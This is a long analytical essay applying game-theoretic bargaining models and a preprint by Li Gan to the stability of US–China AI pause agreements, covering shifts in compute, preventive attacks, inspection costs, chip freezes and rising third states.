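With d = 0.9, p1 = 0.7 and c = 0.1, the right side is 0.04. If A's chance of winning falls to 0.6, the left side is 0.09 and A prefers conflict. Fighting now is worth 6 to A and peace is worth at most 5.5. To prevent conflict, B would have to hand over one and a half years' worth of the prize in a single year. If A's chance falls only to 0.67, the left side is 0.027 and a deal is possible, because peace can be worth up to 6.13 to A. A prefers conflict when its chance of winning falls by more than about 4.4 percentage points.

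In the first case, B would willingly promise A 0.6 a year for ever, because it would keep 0.4, twice what it could expect from a fight. But a year later, fighting would be worth only 0.5 a year to A, so B could demand another 0.1 and A would have to agree. B may be sincere when it makes the promise, but A has to expect that B, or a later government of B, will use its stronger position.

In Fearon's own version, the whole cost of conflict falls at once. A cost of 0.1 a year forever is equivalent to a single cost of 1, which is a full year's prize. After this conversion, his condition is identical to the one above.

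In this model, A fears the peace it will have to accept when B is stronger, not a later attack by B. Fearon gives the example of Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had little choice but to accept a more aggressive Russian policy. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

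The same thing could happen under an AI agreement without any violation. Once B had more chips and a shorter breakout time, it could ask for a higher cap or fewer inspections at the next review, and A's alternative to agreeing would be much worse. Better inspections wouldn't prevent this, and might make A leave sooner by showing it exactly how quickly B was gaining. Powell describes something similar in the 1930s, when Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

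Under this condition, strong parties are also the most easily provoked. If A's chance of winning starts at 0.9, a fall of 2.2 percentage points is enough for conflict, but if it starts at 0.5, the fall has to be 6.7 points. This is because a party that already expects to win almost everything gains little from one year of generous terms.

### How large and how fast a decline must be

The condition above assumes that B, as the rising party, keeps all the savings from avoiding a fight next year. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, made the opposite assumption, so that A could get every concession that B would rather make than fight. With equal costs, his condition is:

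d(p1 − p2) > (1 − d)(1 − p1) + c + dc

In the example, the right side is now 0.22. If A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the left side is only 0.09, so the fall no longer leads to conflict. A's chance would have to fall below about 0.46 for that to happen. In Powell's later article, the winner bears the damage, which is a share of the prize. If conflict destroyed a fifth of the prize and the parties cared about the future almost as much as the present, A's chance would have to fall by more than 25 percentage points to cause conflict.

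The two results are consistent because Powell was looking for shifts so large that no division of the prize could prevent conflict. Below that size, the outcome depends on how well each side bargains. The table shows the smallest one-year fall from 0.7 that leads A to prefer conflict, with d = 0.9, for different costs and ways of sharing next year's savings.

| Yearly cost of conflict to each side | B keeps all the savings | Even split | A gets all the savings |
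|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.6 points | 5.6 points | 7.6 points |
| 0.1 | 4.4 points | 14.4 points | 24.4 points |
| 0.3 | 6.7 points | 36.7 points | 66.7 points |

The costs of conflict matter little in the first column, because a party that waits and then has to settle for its fighting value gets an amount that already subtracts those costs. If A can instead expect a share of what peace saves, costs matter a great deal, and a very costly conflict makes sense only if A is about to lose nearly everything.

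Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts in power cause conflict. A shift is large if it exceeds the bargaining surplus, the amount that a fight would destroy, and rapid if it happens faster than B can compensate A. If B could compensate A today for the full value of A's present strength, a later shift wouldn't matter. But B can hand over only so much each year, and it becomes strong enough to stop before it has fully compensated A.

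A slow decline can also be enough if it lasts. Colin Krainin, another political scientist, showed this by following the shift over many years. B doesn't need to become much stronger in any one year, because it can wait until the gains have added up and then demand whatever it could win by fighting. A knows this and counts it against every peaceful deal. If pk is A's chance of winning after k years, then even on Powell's assumption, which favours peace, no peaceful deal can satisfy both sides when:

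d^k × (1 − pk − c) > 1 − p1 + c

Suppose A's chance of winning starts at 0.7 and falls by five percentage points a year, and A cares a lot about the future, with d = 0.98. The right side is 0.4. After one year the left side is 0.245, so no single year's loss would be enough to justify fighting. After five years A's chance is 0.45 and the left side is 0.407, so A would do better to fight at the start. At the same rate of decline, a less patient party with d = 0.9 would never have reason to fight. A government that asks each year only whether it can live with the past year's loss could therefore miss the danger.

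Powell suspected that ordinary economic growth shifts military power too slowly to cause wars in this way, although he admitted that nobody can measure the quantities in such simple models well. AI might be different, because the ratio of American to Chinese AI compute will probably grow by half in 2026, much faster than the relative size of national economies changes.

### What the model means for an AI agreement

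"Conflict" in the model is any wasteful step that lets a party secure its share while it is still strong. Powell found the same logic in coups, civil wars and party politics, where a political party that rarely wins elections may make its policies hard to repeal while it holds office, even if this makes them work less well. A declining party could similarly refuse to sign an AI agreement, train a forbidden system in secret, leave the agreement openly and race, or attack its rival's data centres.

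If a freeze left out new factories and better algorithms, a declining party would have to keep to its limits while its prospects outside the agreement got worse. The parties could also agree to slow the shift. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain from giving up some of its new strength if this prevents an attack.

In an AI agreement, the chance of winning, p, is the chance that a party would get its way if the agreement collapsed, perhaps by being the first to build the forbidden system. A party's share of chips is a crude guide to p. In the earlier worked example, state A began with twice as many chips as state B, or 67% of their combined stock. When B doubled its stock in a year, A's share fell to 50%. If each state's share of chips equaled its chance of winning, this 17-point fall would lead A to prefer conflict even if the two split the later savings evenly. Better algorithms can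 shift p without any new chips, because they shorten A's lead in a race and would probably bring its chance of winning much closer to a half.

The same crude measure gives a different result for the two real rivals. China's share of the two countries' compute would fall from about 12% at the end of 2025 to 8.5% a year later, a drop of about 3.5 points. With d = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the drop would have to be about 11 points before China preferred conflict. China could expect so little from a fight that about a fifth of one year's prize would be enough to persuade it not to fight, if Washington were willing to concede that much for an agreement.

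The United States would be harder to satisfy. If its lead shrank from 24 to one at the end of 2028 to about 10 to one three years later, as in the two-phase case, its share would fall only from 96% to 91%. But the fall in the third year would be 2.1 points, slightly more than the 1.9 at which the United States would prefer conflict. These numbers depend heavily on c and on treating chips as power, so they don't predict when anything would happen. They suggest that a small decline in a dominant country's share could strain an agreement more than a larger decline in a weak country's.

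The prize is the yearly benefit of AI, including income, military strength and political influence. The model assumes that B could hand all of it to A for a year, which no real government could do. B could offer chips, market access or tariff cuts, but it couldn't give away most of what its AI industry earns. If B could give A at most 80% of the prize in the first year, a fall from 0.7 to 0.67 would be enough for conflict, though the same fall is harmless when B can give all of it.

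Some concessions B could offer would also make A stronger for years. Fearon discusses this problem in the case of strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, mainly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more. AI chips are a similar concession. If the United States sold China several hundred thousand chips in return for a cap, it would be giving China the means to break the cap.

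The cost of conflict, c, depends on the kind of conflict the party chooses. A state that refuses to sign loses whatever the agreement would have given it and faces an unrestricted race. A state that cheats also risks discovery, and one that leaves openly can expect its rival to race as well. Attacking a nuclear power could make c far larger than any of these would. On the figures in the table, a declining party would usually have reason to refuse, cheat or leave long before it had reason to attack. Each option also has its own chance of success, so one with a low c may still be a bad choice. A hidden project, for example, may have too few chips to win.

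The model also leaves out the cost of keeping the peace. Powell adds in his later article that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival over the long run would cost more than the expected cost of removing the threat. A party to an AI agreement would have to pay for inspections and intelligence every year and keep enough chips and staff ready to restart its own project. These costs would rise if algorithms kept shortening its rival's breakout time.

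The model fits AI badly in other ways too. In it, the winner keeps the prize forever. If AI works more like electricity or computers, the loser would catch up in a few years, and a declining party would gain much less by acting early. Both sides could also lose, with enormous harm to each, if a race produced an AI that nobody could control. That danger should make agreement easier if both governments believed in it.

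The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, but private companies build most frontier AI. Leaders also differ in how much they value the future: a president with two years left in office may care much less about 2035 than a ruling party that expects to be in power then. In the model, impatience makes conflict less likely, because the fight happens now and the loss it would prevent comes later. With a discount factor of d = 0.8 instead of 0.9, a fall of 10 points is exactly the threshold for conflict.

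The parties in the model also agree about who is rising. In reality, both could expect to decline, as American and Chinese planners might. If A expected its chance to fall from 0.7 to 0.6 and B expected its own to fall from 0.3 to 0.2, both would satisfy the condition for conflict. At least one of them would be wrong, and better information, such as joint estimates of chip production, could help, though it couldn't remove a real decline.

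### Could AI provoke a preventive attack?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited.

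A racing state could avoid this risk if its rivals didn't grasp what superintelligence meant, but that contradicts the argument for racing. It could try to keep its project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think the project would be too large to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win the race themselves, but then the state could hardly be sure of winning. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to build superintelligence and verify that nobody does. Verification would let each government see what its rival was doing now, but a declining party still couldn't know what its rival would do in five years with many more chips. Fearon's problem would therefore remain unless the agreement also limited the shift in power.

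*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to this race. It argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence, and that commitment problems contribute more to that risk than secrets do.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, lists the factors that make a preventive war more or less likely and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed humans. The AI research newsletter Import AI reported that in the published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the odds of an attack depend on what leaders believe about AI. This gives government advisers an awkward choice, because a leader who learns how powerful AI might become may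 also conclude that a rival's project has to be stopped.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller argues that a state might attack because it feared a rival was about to gain the power to disarm it, even if no AI could provide that power. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race could be safer, because the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because it leads companies and governments to cut corners.

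Fearon's two mechanisms help explain their disagreement. A quick race would shorten the time in which states have to guess at each other's abilities, but it would also make power shift faster. Kreps's argument is stronger if secrets, rather than broken promises, are the main cause of conflict.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping the peace through mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that made a bid for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) discuss the plan as an analogue of nuclear deterrence in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. It also matches a point in Fearon's article, that a declining party's bargaining power wouldn't fall if it could commit itself to fight later instead of accepting worse terms. If A could make that threat believable, it wouldn't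 need to act now. But carrying out the threat would hurt A at least as much later as it would today, and B would know that.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. In the model's terms, resilience would reduce what a party loses by falling behind and make an attack less likely to succeed.

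Attacks on data centres are no longer hypothetical, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. But neither Iran nor the United States was trying to stop the other from building superintelligence, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons.

Fearon himself doubts that AI will make attacks on nuclear powers worthwhile. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a state with a huge lead in AI couldn't count on destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. It could never test the plan under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off computer networks. If he is right, a declining nuclear power could still prevent its own conquest, so falling behind in AI would harm it less than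 Katzke and Futerman assume, though it might still lose a great deal of money and influence.

An attack might also achieve little. Bombs can destroy chips and buildings, but the rival would probably still have its algorithms, and copies of its trained models could be stored anywhere. It could rebuild within a few years, with a much stronger reason to cheat. In the model, a party that wins a fight wins permanently, but an attack that only delayed the rival would be worth much less.

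Governments also discount forecasts they don't trust. In the first example, A preferred conflict when it was certain that its chance of winning would fall from 0.7 to 0.6. If A thought its chance might instead stay at 0.7, it would prefer conflict only if it put the probability of the fall above 44%. Predictions about Chinese chip production after 2030 are far too uncertain for most leaders to start a war over. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of the study by Burdette and Demelash, says that uncertainty could either make the pressure to act especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is still unclear.

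Scholars disagree about how common preventive wars are. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, while the political scientist Jack Levy argued that fear of decline alone is rarely enough to cause a war. Fearon cites both and agrees with Levy about 1914.

The best test case for AI may be the American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949. Washington could expect one of the largest and fastest shifts in power in history when the Soviet Union got the bomb. Some American officials discussed a preventive war, but the United States neither started one nor reached an agreement with Moscow. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have required the Soviet Union to accept inspections and give up its own programme, while the United States kept its bombs until international controls were working. Moscow refused. After the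 first Soviet test, in August 1949, President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb.

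## How long a pause can last while computing power grows

In Fearon's and Powell's models, an agreement fails because one state gains on the other, but an agreement can also fail when neither state gains. If two states stop improving their AI and keep installing chips, the gap between their best systems stays the same, but with each month either state could secretly cross it in less time. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November preprint by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan (2026), works out how long such a pause could last before the burden of the inspections needed to protect it outweighed its benefits.

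In Gan's model, two states begin a planned 36-month pause when the leader's AI can automate machine learning engineering. The follower is six months behind. Both stop research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research, and their computing capacity doubles every six months. Without the pause, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the 18 months and the six-month lag from the group behind Plan A, whose own pause would last five years.

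### Why the follower catches up sooner

The follower improves its AI through its own research and through diffusion, which is Gan's term for knowledge that reaches it from the leader. In the model, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader halts and the follower secretly carries on, there is less and less left to learn from the leader, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. If its own research runs at a constant speed a, the gap is G and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, the catch-up time is:

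catch-up time = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap, even though its research speeds up along the way. A leader that halts therefore has more time than the length of its lead before the follower catches up.

Inspectors have less time to find a secret project the longer the pause lasts. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so the follower could do its own research twice as fast after a year and four times as fast after two. Diffusion doesn't speed up, so the catch-up time shrinks more slowly than research speeds up. A secret project started at month 12 would catch up in 8.61 months, and one started at month 24 would need 5.74. A promise to find any breakout within a year would therefore be good enough on the first day of the pause but not a year later. If a project started at month 12 and inspectors found it ten months later,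 they would have kept their promise, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

Catch-up time is the breakout time for a cheat who only has to match the halted leader. If the leader needs a month to restart, inspectors must find the cheat's project at least a month before the cheat catches up. Gan calls the time inspectors have the "response window".

A follower that cheats might not need its declared data centres, because its own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. That is close to the 1.5% of chips that, according to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's inspectors might miss. Plan A's hidden project takes far longer than Gan's follower because it has to gain a decisive advantage, while the follower only has to match a system it is six months behind.

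### What the inspections are worth

Gan gives both states the same payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to the state |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't answer in time | 3.2 |
| Both states pause | 2.5 |
| Both states race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

In these payoffs, survival is worth 1 and control over AI is worth another 4, which the states share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each state's expected payoff is therefore 90% of 3, minus 0.2, which is 2.5. A state that breaks out successfully gets 80% of 5, minus 0.8, which is 3.2.

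Without inspections, each state does better by advancing regardless of what its rival does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. Inspections can change this. A state that learns of a breakout in time will restart its own programme, because it gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. The state that broke out then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

Suppose inspectors would turn up evidence of a secret project m times a month on average, at random, and each state pays 27m for this. The chance that a cheat escapes notice for a window of w months is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if:

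e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

Therefore, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. But neither state will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, which limits m to 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 (about one finding every 18 months). The two limits meet when the window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

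| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The two states can cooperate until month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches 6.89 months. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both states would refuse to pay for inspections because they would gain more from racing.

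### What moves the date

The result depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, the states need a window of 3.45 months, and the agreement lasts through month 31.8. After that, the time left in the 36-month pause is shorter than a cheater would need to catch up, so the game no longer applies. At double the cost, they need 13.79 months, which is more than they have on the first day, so the agreement never starts.

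Each month that the leader's government needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. The agreement's last date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to month 10.9 if it takes two.

The states could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research otherwise produces half as much knowledge as the leader's. In a simulation of a 36-month pause, the chance of catastrophe falls by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%, if the follower matches the leader. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoffs, which raises the value of pausing to 2.6 and extends the agreement to month 25.5. The extension disappears if inspecting the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

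Two states that are more alike have less time. The table shows Gan's results for several pairs with the original monitoring cost.

| The two states | Window at the start, in months | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of its initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, with the leader's compute and no diffusion | 4.4 | never |
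| Equal states, where a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | never |
| Equal states, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal states, where an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as the gap closes, and it benefits fully from new chips. If the states are level, one that cheats takes the lead immediately, so Gan has to ask how long a lead must be to be decisive. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating.

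If the leader expects 55% of the control over AI after a race, instead of half, the follower gains less from pausing and more from breaking out, and the last date falls to month 10.8. At 60%, it falls to month 2.9. With Gan's other numbers, a state that expected less than a third of the control would rather wait than race, so its threat to race in response to a breakout wouldn't be credible. China had about 12% of the two countries' combined compute at the end of 2025. If control followed compute, these payoffs couldn't describe an agreement between China and the United States.

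If the American lead grew, China would need longer to catch up, which would give Washington more time to respond, but Beijing would have less reason to keep the agreement. Gan considers these two effects separately, and the model doesn't show which would be larger.

### How this differs from a shift in power

In Powell's condition, a party prefers conflict because its chance of winning a fight is falling. Gan points out that nothing so visible has to change during a pause. The capability gap between the two states and their payoffs from a race are the same at month 24 as on the first day. Only their latent capacity, what they could do with their chips if they cheated, has grown. A government that judged the agreement by comparing the two countries' best models would see no reason to worry.

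The remedies also differ between the two models. In Powell's model, a rising party can sometimes keep the peace by compensating a declining one. In Gan's model, a payment from one state to the other wouldn't lengthen the response window, and it would leave the payer with less to gain from the agreement. Making pausing better for both states, or monitoring cheaper, does help.

The two problems could also occur together. Gan works out each review date separately and doesn't consider what the states would do if both knew the agreement would end at month 18.9. Either might want to cheat before then, while its rival was still paying for inspections and expecting compliance. But if the states expected to keep renewing the agreement, they would have more to lose by cheating, which could help them cooperate.

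### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls the payoffs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The physical part of the model can test them because it estimates the risk of catastrophe separately. In its simulations, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a completed pause has a 2.3% chance. When these risks replace the assumed 40% and 10%, the agreement can't begin until month 6.1 and ends at month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than restart, so the threat to restart couldn't deter cheating. After six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat believable. In a milder version of the scenario, in which a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1 because the states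 gain too little by pausing.

The last date of 18.9 months also depends on Gan's assumption that the leader's window stays at 12 months for the whole pause. Gan calculates the follower's window but not the leader's, although the leader's chips multiply too. If the leader's window also shrinks, and a breakout is decisive once the leader has made 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the last date falls to 12.4 months.

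Gan's results also require that overtaking the halted leader is valuable in itself. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The follower gets ahead, but the leader still reaches AI that surpasses human scientists first, at month 39.6. The leader restarts with three years' worth of new chips, while the follower has nobody left to learn from and does research at 13% of the leader's speed. If only arriving first counts, the follower gains nothing by cheating and only the leader's cheating matters. By Gan's formula for the leader's window, the agreement would then last until month 22.8. If a temporary lead is enough to do serious harm, for example by disabling a rival's defences, the earlier date is more relevant.

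Even before month 18.9, the agreement offers weak protection. On the first day, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would give only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. This is enough in the model because a 68% chance of a payoff of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 average out to 2.5, the same payoff as complying. But few governments would accept a two-in-three chance that a rival's breakout would succeed. Even if they spent as much on monitoring as the agreement was worth to them, they would catch only about half of all breakouts in time. To keep the chance of success below 10%, they would need a window of about 41 months, which they never have.

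The monitoring cost matters most in this calculation, and Gan's figure of 27 isn't based on real costs. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, put the cost of the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, or perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. At the start of Gan's pause, monitoring already takes 57% of what each state gains by cooperating. If governments thought that an uncontrolled race could kill everyone, a few billion dollars would be small by comparison, so Gan's model may end the agreement too early. But the main drawback of monitoring may be that it exposes military secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to prove compliance can also reveal such secrets. Gan doesn't account for this. Spending more on monitoring also might not find more hidden chips if they were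 somewhere inspectors couldn't look.

The assumed growth in compute, a doubling every six months or fourfold each year, is on the high side. Epoch AI estimates that capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Global AI Compute Is Doubling Every 7 Months*, though its data cover only 10% to 20% of global AI cluster performance. Refitting the model to a seven-month doubling extends the agreement to about month 21. With the slower growth that AI 2027 forecast, 2.25 times a year, the agreement lasts until about month 29, after which the planned end of the pause would come before a cheat could catch up. Gan reports that with a three-month doubling, it would last only until month 10.9. The length of the leader's takeoff matters much less, since doubling it to 36 months extends the agreement only to month 19.1.

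### What a freeze on compute would do

If the agreement stopped both states from adding chips, the follower's own research wouldn't speed up during the pause. With Gan's parameters, it would then take about 15 months to catch up, whenever it started cheating. Under the original pause, a follower that cheated on the first day would need only 12 months, because its secret project would gain new chips while it was running.

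A state willing to build a forbidden system might also break the freeze. If it resumed adding chips at the old rate on the day it started cheating, it would need 12 months to catch up, whatever the date. That is well above the 6.89 months the agreement requires. In this model, a freeze would keep the follower's window from ever closing.

If monitoring were expensive, the agreement could depend on whether the freeze still held after cheating began. At double the original monitoring cost, the states need a window of 13.79 months. If chip stocks stayed fixed, the follower would need 15 months to catch up and the leader would need about 17 months to make the progress that previously took 12, so the agreement could start. If a cheating state could add chips, both times would be 12 months and the agreement would fail. A freeze helps less when the states are nearly equal. A follower six months behind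 with the same compute as the leader would need about 5.1 months to catch up instead of 4.4, which is still too short.

Slower growth may be enough for the pause to last as planned. If compute doubled once a year during the pause instead of twice, the follower's catch-up time wouldn't fall to 6.89 months until about month 42, after the planned pause had ended. Old chips would also fail, but if the stock were frozen and lost 9% a year, this would lengthen the catch-up time by less than a month over two years.

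Freezing the chip stock would also make the end of the pause safer. After 36 months of growth in its chip stock, the leader in Gan's simulation needs only 3.6 months to go from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. If the stock had been frozen during the pause and grown only afterward, the same progress would take 18 months, giving governments much longer to notice a problem and stop.

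The calculation leaves out improvements in algorithms. The pause forbids research on them, but academics, companies in other countries and secret teams might continue it. Suppose the algorithms available to a cheat improve threefold a year, the rate in the earlier worked example, and that each threefold improvement helps its research as much as tripling its compute. With chips frozen, the agreement would then last until about month 25, only six months longer than with growing compute and no outside improvement in algorithms.

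A freeze on chips might also slow progress in algorithms. From 2019 to 2025, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans, grew at a steady rate, and so did the compute used to train AI. Assuming that spending on compute also produces better algorithms, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive from these trends that task length must grow in proportion to compute. If they are right, freezing compute would eventually stop most progress. But they describe their experimental evidence as limited, and their model assumes that AI systems cannot keep improving their own software without more chips. That assumption is the one most likely to fail during Gan's pause, which begins just when AI can automate machine learning engineering.

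Plan A lets compute grow and holds algorithms back, which is the opposite of a compute freeze. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant suggested heavily restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, and thought that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another pointed out that Plan A makes a sudden algorithmic breakthrough more dangerous, because there would be so many chips to run it on. Gan's model supports the second point in one respect. A discovery that doubled the speed of the follower's own research would have the same effect as another 12 months of compute growth. On the first day, it would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.61, which still leaves enough time to respond. At month 12, it would cut the catch-up time from 8.61 months to 5.74, a slightly smaller loss, but one that leaves less than the 6.89 months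 the agreement needs.

### A simpler test of stability

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when two states would keep an AI agreement without modelling chips or time at all. They are mainly interested in a proposed device on AI chips that could prove what a chip had computed or block forbidden work. They give the agreement a value of 1 to each state, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. A state has no reason to defect if:

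value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to defect wins < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe in a race is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the first state to defect has less than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep the defector's chance below that. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That figure includes futures in which countries cooperate, so the risk in a race should be higher.

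If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls from 74% to 56%, which a defector with a modest head start might reach. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a state would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the original 74% would fall to about 68%.

The same test applies to joining an agreement. With winning still worth 1.5, a leader that expects an 80% chance of winning would sign if it thought a race had more than about a 17% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader saw less danger, the follower could offer concessions that made the agreement worth more to it.

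Aarne and Petrie's calculation treats a cheat's chance of winning as fixed, but Gan's catch-up times suggest it would rise during a pause. Suppose a cheat always wins if nobody notices in time, and otherwise has an even chance. If inspectors produced a finding every ten months on average, a state that began cheating on the first day would have about a 65% chance of winning, compared with 71% if it began at month 12 and 78% at month 24. The chance would exceed 74% at about month 17, so an agreement that passed Aarne and Petrie's test at signing would then fail it.

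Aarne and Petrie also compare an agreement in which chips only report what they are doing with one in which chips refuse forbidden work. Chips that enforce the rules make it harder for a state to leave suddenly. But if one state secretly found a way around the restrictions, its rival would have to unlock its own chips before it could respond. They therefore expect an agreement based on reporting to be more stable, provided that detection is quick. Gan's results on delay support this view. If unlocking the chips took two months, the agreement in the main example would last until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. The advantage of reporting is smaller if a state that cheated could do decisive damage within hours, before others could respond, though Aarne and Petrie didn't think this plausible in 2025.

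## Rising third states outside a two-party agreement

Gan's model and the worked example both contain only two states, but an agreement between the United States and China would not stop other countries from building data centres. The two parties choose a cap that keeps each of them safe from the other. If a state outside the agreement keeps adding chips, it will eventually catch up with them and then overtake them while they keep to the cap. Because that state has made no commitments, it has no violations to hide, and inspectors have no right to enter its data centres.

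### When a third state reaches the cap

The date depends on how far below the cap the third state starts and how fast it grows:

months to reach the cap = doubling time × log₂(cap ÷ third state's stock)

A third state with 10% of the capped stock must grow its stock tenfold to reach the cap, which takes about 3.3 doublings. If its stock doubles every ten months, that takes about 33 months. Doubling every ten months means growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for Nvidia chips worldwide, so the state would only have to keep pace with the market. Starting from 1% doubles the wait to about 66 months.

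A tighter cap widens the two parties' margins against each other, but each halving of the cap lets a third state reach it one doubling time sooner. The table shows how many months a state needs to reach the cap if it starts at 10% of the original cap.

| Cap | Stock doubles every 7 months | Every 10 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23 | 33 | 66 |
| Halved | 16 | 23 | 46 |
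| Cut to a quarter | 9 | 13 | 26 |

The parties might have to keep lowering their compute limit. Scher and Thiergart calculated that such a limit must fall by a factor of three each year to offset better algorithms. If A and B cut their chip stocks at that rate, a third state that began with 10% of the original cap and doubled its stock every ten months would catch up with them after about 14 months.

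Scher and colleagues expect a similar date. They think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they think the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. They say nobody knows how long that developer would then need to reach superintelligence.

In the worked example, suppose state C stays outside the agreement with 10,000 H100-equivalents and doubles its stock every ten months. It overtakes B after 23 months and A after 33. After two years it has about 53,000 and, with the same algorithms as everyone else, needs 61 days for the forbidden run. A would need only 32 days and B 64, but both would have to restart their programmes first. If A learned of C's run on the day it started and took 30 days to set up its own, it would finish in 62 days, one day after C. With the same notice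 and setup time, B would finish in 94 days.

### Which party loses more

B is in trouble ten months before A, only because it has fewer chips. It will ask for a higher cap while A still sees no need for one. A higher cap would also reduce B's margin against a breakout by A. If both states had doubled their stocks at signing, A's forbidden run would have taken 145 days instead of 289, and B's margin would have been about 85 days instead of 229.

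The dispute gets worse if C is allied with A or B. If C sides with A, B at first faces 2.2 times as many chips as it owns, but three times as many after two years and four times as many after 33 months. B could reasonably demand that C's chips count towards A's allowance, and A could reasonably answer that it doesn't control C. If C sides with B, A loses the lead it held at signing, because after two years B and C together have more chips than A.

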